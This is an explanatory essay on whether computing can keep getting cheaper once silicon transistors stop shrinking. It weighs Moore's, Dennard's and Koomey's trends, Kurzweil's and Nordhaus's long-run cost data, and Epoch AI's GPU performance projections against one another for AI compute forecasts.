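# Can computing keep getting cheaper after silicon reaches its limits?

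## What it means for computing to double in price-performance

The price-performance of computing is the amount of calculation that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. It has grown roughly exponentially since the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on artificial intelligence (AI) and its hardware, cites an estimate that the price-performance of ordinary processors has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or doubled about every 2.3 years. Over that period, engineers moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to silicon chips, and nearly all processors today use a single silicon technology, CMOS. CMOS transistors cannot shrink forever, but many AI forecasts rely on the doubling continuing for decades. Evaluating that assumption requires separating several trends that people often lump together as "Moore's law".

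### Operations, dollars and bits

The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can do per second. Dividing that speed by the chip's price gives FLOP/s per dollar, the usual measure of price-performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this measure for GPUs, which do many calculations at once and are used for most AI training.

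A buyer cares more about the total work a chip will do per dollar over its life, measured in FLOP per dollar. This equals FLOP/s per dollar multiplied by the seconds of use and by the share of peak speed that real programs reach. Epoch AI lists 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, and prices chips of that family at about $26,000 in 2025, which gives 2.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If the chip runs for four years at a third of its peak speed, each dollar buys about 10¹⁷ FLOP, not counting electricity. Running it for eight years instead would double FLOP per dollar without changing FLOP/s per dollar.

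These figures also depend on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. More bits make a number more exact but take more storage and circuitry to process. Neural networks work well with less exact numbers, so AI developers have moved to shorter formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits built to multiply grids of numbers, raised performance about tenfold. Part of the growth in FLOP/s per dollar therefore comes from less precise operations. One correction, which Epoch AI uses in its latest price series, is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each, so that a chip shows no gain if it doubles its speed by halving its bits.

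### Transistors and process nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch. In the type used in modern processors, current flows between two contacts, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon beneath a third contact, the gate. A gate voltage above a threshold turns the switch on, and a lower voltage turns it off. The circuits that add and multiply are networks of these switches.

Brooks explains in *The End of Moore's Law* that making chips resembles printing. Machines project patterns of light onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, while gases deposit material on its surface or etch it away. The factory then cuts the wafer into chips. A single run through these steps produces every component on the wafer, so the work hardly depends on how many components the pattern contains. Printing the components smaller makes each one cheaper, as long as enough of the chips work.

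A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Each node historically cut the smallest printable dimension by about 30 percent, according to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, this halved the area of a transistor and doubled the number that fit on a given piece of silicon. Node names once referred to a real length, but they no longer do. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* gives the example of "5 nm" chips, in which neighbouring gates sit 48 nanometres apart and the finest wires 36. Atoms do limit shrinking, but node names make that limit look much closer than it is. Brooks, writing just before "10 nm" chips went on sale, reasoned that 5 nm features would be only about 20 silicon atoms wide and that shrinking was therefore almost over.

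### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a four-page article about the cost of components. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the odds that a defect ruins the whole chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number, which Moore (1965) put at 50. He observed that this number was doubling every year and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth of what it did in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. Brooks counts only four real data points for integrated circuits behind this extrapolation.

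Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown by a factor of about 65,000 since 1959. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes a factor of 20 to larger chips, 32 to finer lines, and the remaining 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly the removal of wasted space between components. Removing the little waste that was left could add perhaps another factor of four, so Moore forecast that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version in use today. By Moore's account, the popular claim that computers double in performance every 18 months came from an Intel colleague, Dave House, who combined the growing number of transistors with their growing speed.

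The link from counting transistors to saving money runs through an identity in Flamm's paper:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × area per transistor

For decades the processing cost stayed almost flat, because occasional moves to larger wafers offset the rising cost of equipment. With the area per transistor halving at every node, the cost of a transistor fell by about 21 percent a year when nodes arrived every three years, and by almost 30 percent a year once they arrived every two. By the same identity, if processing costs rise as fast as area falls, chips keep getting denser but transistors stop getting cheaper. Industry leaders disagree about whether this has happened. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, while Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, said it was "alive and well". The Chip Letter suggests that loose definitions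 may explain the disagreement.

### Dennard scaling

Cheap transistors would have been of limited use if packing them together had melted the chip. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to avoid this. Shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, lower the voltage by κ, and raise by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that control how the silicon conducts. The current then falls by κ and the switch works κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². Area falls by κ² too, and the heat per unit of area does not change:

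(V/κ)(I/κ) ÷ (A/κ²) = VI/A

For one process node, the scaling factor κ is about 1.4. The same area of silicon holds twice as many transistors, each transistor switches 1.4 times faster, and the chip runs no hotter. Dennard's team built transistors at two scales that differed by a factor of 5, and their electrical behaviour closely matched the predictions.

A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. How steeply it grows depends on temperature and the charge of the electron, neither of which changes with the size of the device. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in 1974, when thresholds were still high enough to keep the leak small. By the early 2000s, leakage had become a substantial part of a chip's power. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explains that designers could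 not lower the threshold further, and that lowering the supply voltage alone would have slowed the switches. From the 130 nm node onward, around 2002, supply voltage fell slowly if at all. Heat had already been building up because designers had raised clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves improved, and power per area had grown about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s.

By the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors no longer kept heat per area constant. Manufacturers largely gave up on faster clocks and put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that a program can divide. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without constant heat per area. This fits the years up to about 2005. Transistor counts have kept rising since then without that condition, though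 each new generation has brought a smaller gain in speed.

### Koomey's law

Energy efficiency follows its own trend, named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer unveiled in 1946, to the machines of 2009. Efficiency grew even faster in the vacuum-tube era, so the trend is older than the chip and does not depend on Dennard's rules alone.

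That long average hides a slowdown. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"*, found that energy efficiency doubled every 2.7 years after 2000, compared with about every 1.5 years in the half century before. Over a decade, the slower rate gives a thirteenfold gain instead of a hundredfold one. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Leading AI chips have done somewhat better, with efficiency doubling every two years, according to Rahman in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*.

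### Price-performance as a trend of its own

A dollar buys more computation when transistors become cheaper, faster or cooler, when designs give more of the chip to arithmetic, when number formats get shorter, or when sellers accept thinner profit margins. Price-performance can therefore improve faster or slower than Moore's law. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It doubled every 2.1 years among the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, though Epoch suspected that this faster rate reflected laboratories choosing better chips over time. For AI chips sold since 2023, the doubling time is 1.7 years.

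Brooks objects that a well-known chart of calculations per second per constant dollar, which Ray Kurzweil began and the investor Steve Jurvetson extended, draws one line through very different machines. It includes the code-breaking machines of the 1940s, the general-purpose computers that followed, and, at the end, GPUs. Because GPUs are superb at some problems and poor at many others, Brooks considers the continuity partly an illusion. His objection is a good one for ordinary software, but it has less force for neural networks, which mostly multiply and add long streams of numbers, a task GPUs do well.

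### Why AI forecasters care

Forecasters commonly estimate the effective compute behind an AI system's training as a product:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is measured in dollars and price-performance in FLOP per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have reduced the FLOP needed for a given result since a base year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, which is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch measures separately. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, so effective compute, the product of all three, would grow roughly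 eighteenfold a year.

Price-performance is currently the smallest of the three factors, but spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion today, it would equal the world's annual economic output in about nine years. After that, cheaper computation and better algorithms would have to supply nearly all the growth. The effect of a slowdown depends on whether algorithms can improve without more compute for experiments. The 2025 paper's model assumes they cannot, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, since it rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

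For long forecasts, then, a good deal hangs on the doubling time. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive assumed 2.5 years. If price-performance doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. From 2026 to 2100 *t* is 74, and the three rates that Epoch measured give very different results:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings by 2100 | Price-performance multiplies by | Cost in 2100 of computation worth $1 billion in 2026 |
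|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 32% | 30 | 8 × 10⁸ | about $1.20 |
| 2.1 years | 39% | 35 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | about 2.5 cents |
| 1.7 years | 50% | 44 | 1 × 10¹³ | under a hundredth of a cent |

A difference of less than ten months in the doubling time changes the projected price-performance in 2100 by a factor of about 16,000. The fastest rate is also based on only three years of sales, and Epoch AI gives its doubling time a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Projections to 2100 from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than a million.

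The date when the doubling stops matters even more. If it stopped in 2040, the total gain would be about fiftyfold at the slowest rate in the table and three hundredfold at the fastest, both far below the smallest figure for 2100. People disagree about when that will be. Some expect new technologies to replace silicon, as silicon replaced the vacuum tube, and to keep the doubling going through the century. Others expect progress to stop soon after transistors stop shrinking, because they see no replacement that would make a useful operation cheaper. Still others expect many more doublings, but think physical limits will cap the number regardless of ingenuity or money.

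## The view that the doubling will outlast silicon

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who works at Google, has made the best-known case that computing will keep getting cheaper after silicon reaches its limits. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats the integrated circuit, or silicon chip, as the fifth technology to sustain a growth in computation per dollar that began with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. If he is right, that growth can continue after Moore's law ends.

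### Five technologies and one trend

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The earliest were electromechanical, and later ones used relays (switches worked by an electromagnet), then vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, but the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over as the old one slows. Kurzweil argued in an interview in the early 2000s that this happens because researchers come under pressure to create the next technology when they can see the end of the current one.

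The combined curve rose faster than an ordinary exponential. By Kurzweil's count, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The proposed cause is feedback, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil's model makes power proportional to knowledge, and makes knowledge grow in proportion to power:

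V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so V grows as e^(abt)

This is an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, and the growth rate itself starts to rise.

The model's prediction depends heavily on the second equation. Suppose new knowledge gets harder to find, so that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional only to the square root of computing power. With constant spending, V then grows as the square of time, far slower than exponentially. With exponentially growing spending, V still grows exponentially, but only for as long as the spending does. Kurzweil calls the model conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. The equations assume that research effort keeps yielding steady returns, an assumption that has to be tested against data.

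Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that every real exponential process eventually exhausts or disrupts itself, as a nuclear chain reaction does when it consumes or scatters its fuel. Kurzweil had already addressed this objection in his essay, arguing that rabbits in a new habitat run out of food, but technology feeds on knowledge and variety, which it also produces. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, and expects it to become relevant "within a couple of centuries". Both therefore expect the growth to end, but they disagree about when.

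### Room at small scales and growing demand

In a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman gave a reason to think the limit is distant. He saw nothing in physical law to stop engineers from making computer parts far smaller, and imagined wires 10 to 100 atoms across. He calculated that if each bit took up a cube of 125 atoms, all the world's books would fit in a speck of dust.

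Chip makers have since used up much of the room in two dimensions. The finest wires on a "5 nm" chip are already less than 100 atoms wide. There is much more room in the third dimension, and Kurzweil expects the sixth technology to fill it. The 2001 essay favours circuits made of carbon nanotubes and also lists three-dimensional silicon, optical, DNA and quantum computing. Four years later, the contents page of *The Singularity is Near* still called nanotubes the best bet. But Feynman's argument covers only what physics permits, not what a dense three-dimensional circuit would cost to make or cool. Stacking layers adds transistors but doesn't make them more efficient, so most must stay off at any moment unless each one uses less energy.

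Other supporters of the view argue from economics. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially, whatever kind of device is being made. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that defends Kurzweil's curve, applies this reasoning to AI chips. It argues that as demand grows, larger volumes and better manufacturing could make chips much cheaper even if they hardly get faster.

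Scale probably does lower prices, but perhaps not by enough. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the savings possible once chip designs stabilize. Manufacturers could spread research costs over more years, buyers could use each chip for longer before it became obsolete, and larger production volumes would bring further savings. Cotra estimated that each effect would cut the cost of computing by about a factor of two, for a combined factor of about eight, or three more doublings.

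### Nordhaus's record of computing costs

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the best independent evidence on the long-run trend. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) gives prices and speeds for 253 devices and compares them with a clerk calculating by hand in 1850. The clerk, whose speed counts as one unit, could add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in about 80 seconds.

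No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several. Addition times cover the early machines, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and word length cover the mid-century ones, and standard sets of programs cover the rest. The cost of a computation includes running costs and the yearly cost of owning the machine, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. To check whether linking the tests had introduced errors, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as the clerk in this direct test, and 4.1 × 10¹¹ times as fast according to the linked index.

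Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all of the fall came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. The yearly rates below are logarithmic, so dividing 0.693 by the rate gives the number of years the cost took to halve.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Cost halved every | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relays |
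| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | vacuum tubes, transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | transistors, first microprocessors |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | transistors, microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | microprocessors |

These figures support Kurzweil on two points. Costs were already falling fast before anyone made a chip, and they kept falling through the moves from tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. The near-yearly halving after 1985 also matches the rate in his essay.

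The early part of the curve is less well supported. Kurzweil says speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910, but Nordhaus finds almost no trend before the Second World War. A different method, comparing typical machines from each era, gives gains of around 3 percent a year, about the same as the rest of the economy. Nordhaus warns that the early data are crude, with reasonably reliable figures for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940. But if the trend is really a flat line followed by a steep one, a smooth curve drawn through both will appear to accelerate, and extrapolating that acceleration would be a mistake. Even a simple average depends on the start date. Nordhaus's data give a doubling time of 3.6 years from 1850 and 1.5 years from 1945.

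The S-curves are also hard to find in the table. Progress was slowest from 1975 to 1985, just after the microprocessor arrived, and fastest in the following decade, when no new kind of switch appeared. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period. Mass production also did little to lower the cost of computing with early machines. Makers had built about 8,200 calculators by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, nearly seven doublings of cumulative production, yet the typical cost of a computation fell by only about a third between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939.

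Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using the prices of processors instead of whole computers. Averaged over four benchmarks, the cost of computing on an ordinary processor halved every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years over the next decade, and only about every 21 years after 2015. For GPUs, the halving time rose from 2.1 years before 2015 to 3.7 years afterwards. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* also found a doubling time of 3.7 years near the top of the market up to early 2017. The switch to GPUs kept the trend going, as Kurzweil's followers would expect, but much more slowly than in the 1990s.

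### How Kurzweil's forecasts have done

Kurzweil measured future computers against the human brain, which the 2001 essay credits with 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second: 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations a second per connection. The forecasts come from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines, where C is calculations per second per $1,000 in year *y*:

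log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula's doubling time shrinks from 14 months in 2001 to under 11 months in 2026 and about four months in 2100. For years from 2000 onward, Kurzweil also changed the unit to the simple calculations used in neural networks, which the essay describes as at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
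| A supercomputer matches one brain | 2001 | 2010 | about three years late |
| $1,000 buys one brain | 2001 | about 2023 | short by a factor of 50 to 250 |
| Moore's law ends | 2001 | 2019 at the latest | transistor counts still rising |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second | 2005 | early 2030s | about 2039 at the current rate |
| $1,000 buys the power of all human brains | 2001 | about 2049 | not yet due |

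Nordhaus puts the supercomputer record at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in November 2006, and its growth at 87 percent a year. At that pace the record would have reached the brain estimate in 2013.

The 2023 forecast is the most important one for price-performance. The LessWrong post points to an AMD graphics card that performed 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $270, or 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. A commenter countered with an Nvidia card that performed 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second for about $1,600, or 4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula predicted those levels by 2016 and 2018, so the hardware was between four and seven years behind. Kurzweil could fairly call that a small delay on a century-long curve, and the essay says that errors of several orders of magnitude move the dates by only a few years. That defence works only if growth is as fast as the formula requires.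 Google's TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's latest series, provides about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations a second per $1,000. With a doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will not buy the computing power of one brain until the mid-2030s.

Kurzweil's later figures also show a slowdown. According to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling every 16 months. That is faster than most other estimates, but the 2001 formula implied a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period. The new book's main chart, which starts in 1939, shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth with a doubling time that is no longer shrinking.

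The LessWrong post replies that recent data cover only the flattening part of one S-curve, and that a new technology could restore the old pace. It predicted roughly a thousandfold gain between 2023 and 2030. Kurzweil's formula gives about a tenfold gain in the first three of those years, whereas Epoch AI's doubling time gives a 3.4-fold gain. The longer-range forecasts require an even sharper acceleration. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 book's argument, has $1,000 buying 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. That would require a doubling about every five months.

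In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu) reported that Kurzweil still stood by his decades-old forecasts of human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045. Rapid progress in AI makes the first date look much more plausible than it did in 2005, but it is weak evidence about the price of computing, because spending and better algorithms have each contributed more to that progress than cheaper chips. A month later, the economist John Quiggin took the opposite side in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), republishing a 2005 review that treats Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's whole case. Kurzweil has always answered that Moore's law is only one technology's part of a longer trend, so his case depends on another technology continuing that trend after silicon.

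### What would count as a successor

Moving through five technologies took four handovers. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to reason from a short run of successes, puts the chance of another success after *n* in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four handovers give an 83 percent chance that the next will succeed. Counting only the two within Nordhaus's period of fast progress gives 75 percent for the next handover and 60 percent for the next two together. These odds may be too generous, because people study computing for its unusual record. Nordhaus knew of no other product with comparable gains. Electricity became 6 percent cheaper a year relative to wages in the half century after its introduction, compared with 47 percent for computing after the war.

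The trend also depends on which machines are plotted. Steve Jurvetson, who maintains the extended version of Kurzweil's chart, explains in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) that it shows only the machines at the frontier. It leaves out thousands of others, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. That is reasonable for a buyer who can always choose the best machine, though the best machines have become more specialised. Jurvetson added Google's AI chips "by popular request", according to *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), and the last point on the 2024 chart is a prediction for 2026. He sees the moves from Intel's processors to GPUs, and now to chips designed only for neural networks, as the latest handovers from one technology to the next, and advises businesses to plan on 20 more years of the trend.

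However, all of those chips are CMOS. They get more useful arithmetic out of each transistor, but that gain runs out once nearly the whole chip is doing useful arithmetic. A successor in Kurzweil's original sense would replace the silicon switch itself. In Nordhaus's data, transistor computers appear in 1956, five years before the last vacuum-tube machine, and microprocessors appear in 1971, eight years before the last machine built from single transistors. Both new technologies were running real programs in machines with a known price while the older technology was still in use.

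*Transformative AI and Compute* expects the field to switch once an alternative becomes both more efficient and cheaper. For AI, a fair test would be whether a machine on sale today can run a whole neural network, including memory and data movement, at a cost per operation that is close to that of the best CMOS chip and falling faster. No optical, nanotube or other non-CMOS computer passes this test yet. Kurzweil (2007) expected a nanotube circuit on the market the following year, but nearly all processors are still silicon.

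One commenter on the LessWrong post replies that the next technology always looks like a fringe idea at first, because engineers had rejected it for flaws that new materials later fix. The history partly supports this, and a successor does not have to be ready until CMOS stalls. But a new switch would have to beat an industry with decades of cumulative production behind it, whereas the transistor had to beat one that built a small number of expensive machines. The economic argument for ever-cheaper computing therefore also favours silicon over any replacement.

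## The view that progress stops soon after transistors stop shrinking

If nothing replaces silicon, computing can keep getting cheaper only while silicon chips improve. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the fastest GPUs will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, a few years after their transistors stop shrinking. Other writers reach similar conclusions from the economics and history of chip-making, though the dates they give range from 2018 to the 2050s.

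### A model with two limits

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 features of each chip, such as memory size and clock speed, and found that two of them account for about 95 percent of the variation in speed. One is process size, the number in the name of the manufacturing node. The other is the number of cores, the small arithmetic units that work in parallel on a GPU. Their fitted equation is:

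log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Speed here means peak speed on 32-bit numbers, without tensor cores. Doubling the number of cores raises it by 89 percent, while halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by only 32 percent. Smaller transistors therefore help mostly by making room for more cores.

In the data, process size halved every 4.8 years and the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years. The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. For process size, it draws the limit at random from a range that starts near 0.7 nanometres, about the width of three silicon atoms. The median is 1.5 nanometres, and nearly all draws fall below 3 nanometres. The low end is based on a laboratory transistor with a fin one molecular layer thick, and the high end on a published estimate of the shortest workable silicon gate.

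After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest for a GPU used in notable AI work was about 2.4 million. The model therefore includes a second limit, on how few transistors a core can have, with a median of about 1.35 million. In the model, chips stop getting faster once they reach both limits.

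Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran this projection 1,000 times for leading GPUs. The median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second, and speed levelled off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For typical GPUs, the dates were 2034 and 2039, and speed levelled off at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Both groups should have the same physical ceiling. They consider the result for typical GPUs an overestimate, but the difference suggests that the projected ceiling depends on the extrapolated trends as well as on the size of atoms.

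### The ceiling and the GPUs of 2026

The newest GPUs are already within the predicted range. AMD lists 3.15 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32 bits for its MI455X, which it launched in July 2026 and builds with "2 nm" and "3 nm" processes. Nvidia lists 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for its Rubin GPU. If leading GPUs keep doubling in speed every 2.7 years, as they did in the model's data, one will pass 10¹⁵ in about 2031.

The MI455X can also be used to check the fitted equation. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* describes a chip with 256 processor groups, each with four units that handle 32 threads each, or 32,768 cores in all. With that core count, the equation predicts 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 40 percent of the real figure. Much of the difference arises because each core can now process two 32-bit operations at once. The prediction is decent for an equation fitted to chips from 2021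 and earlier.

But the same chip has nearly 10 million transistors per core, seven times the model's median limit. According to the model, AMD could get several times more 32-bit speed from the transistors it already has. AMD has used them for other things because AI developers have little use for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The table gives peak speeds in FLOP/s. The 32-bit matrix figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

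| Type of arithmetic | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 32-bit, matrix | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16-bit, matrix | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8-bit, matrix | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4-bit, matrix | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ |

Rubin is about 31 times faster at 16-bit matrix arithmetic than at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI found a roughly tenfold gap in 2023, so the part of the market that the model leaves out has been growing faster than the part it covers. Shorter numbers explain a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 15, or almost four doublings, comes from tensor cores and the designs around them. That is more than the 3.5 doublings between the best AI chip of 2023, at 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the top of the predicted range.

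*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured the trend with tensor cores included. Across 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure includes a tensor-core format that stores only 19 bits. If that format counts as 32-bit, Rubin reaches 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice the top of the range.

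### What process size leaves out

In an appendix, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concede that process size "seems to be a made-up term". They kept it because it had come to match the smallest real dimension of a transistor, either the length of its gate or the width of its fin. The model's date of 2030 is when this label reaches a certain number. But the number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on how far apart they sit. Designers could pack them closer without making the thinnest part any thinner, and transistors could also stop getting closer together long before a node name reaches 1.5 nanometres.

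Other evidence points to roughly the same time. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that shrinking would level off around 2028. In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), the writer Sarah Constantin cited an estimate that heat alone would make gates shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres switch at random. She expected chips to reach that length by 2030. She also cited a forecast that printing chips with light would reach its limit around 2029.

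The model also leaves out stacked chips, which Constantin expected to help raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. Stacking and larger packages can make a single GPU much faster, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu make this point about larger chips, and it also applies to the GPUs of 2026, which join several pieces of silicon in one package. In other respects the model may overestimate progress, because it has no explicit limit for heat and assumes that research will keep producing gains as before and that programs can spread their work over far more cores.

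### From speed to price

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also convert their ceiling into a price. If GPU prices stay constant and each chip runs for three years, they write, a dollar will buy between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Three years is about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so the lower figure comes from

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁷ s ≈ 10²² FLOP

This range is the lifetime output of a whole GPU and should have been divided by the GPU's price. For a GPU that costs $1,000, the correct range is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar. For one that costs $26,000, as Nvidia's H200 family did in 2025, it is about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁸.

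The correction leaves much less room for progress in the model. The best value that Epoch AI found in 2023 was an AMD gaming card that provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over two years, or 6.3 × 10¹⁸ over three. The published ceiling would allow a further gain of 1,600 to 16,000 times, but the corrected ceiling for a $1,000 GPU allows only 1.5 to 15 times, or four doublings at most. The thousandfold error equals about ten doublings, or 25 years of progress at one doubling every 2.5 years.

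### Why a new switch may not help

Silicon's limits would matter less if another technology were ready to replace it. Igor Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, warned against forecasts that rely on a promising new device. Supporters of such a device tend to compare its speed or energy use with a transistor's, but a computer also needs wires, factories, design tools and suitable programs. Earlier forecasts failed because they overlooked such needs and assumed solutions that nobody had yet developed. The chip industry once expected processors to run at 10 GHz at the 45 nm node, but they ran at 3 to 4 GHz. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing forecast machines with 50 physical qubits by 2012.

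Manufacturing is the first obstacle, because chip factories keep improving while a rival technology is still in the laboratory. In the early 2000s, researchers showed that live viruses could arrange tiny structures on a surface. But known viruses are more than 20 nanometres wide, and by 2014 printing with light had reached the 14 nm node.

Wires are a deeper problem. A thinner wire has more resistance, while a taller or wider one interferes more with its neighbours, so wires can be fast or densely packed but not both. They have become slower relative to transistors with each generation of chips. By 2014, between 50 and 80 percent of the logic gates in high-performance chips were repeaters, which only strengthen signals on long wires. A switch that worked a thousand times faster would leave most of the wire delay in place.

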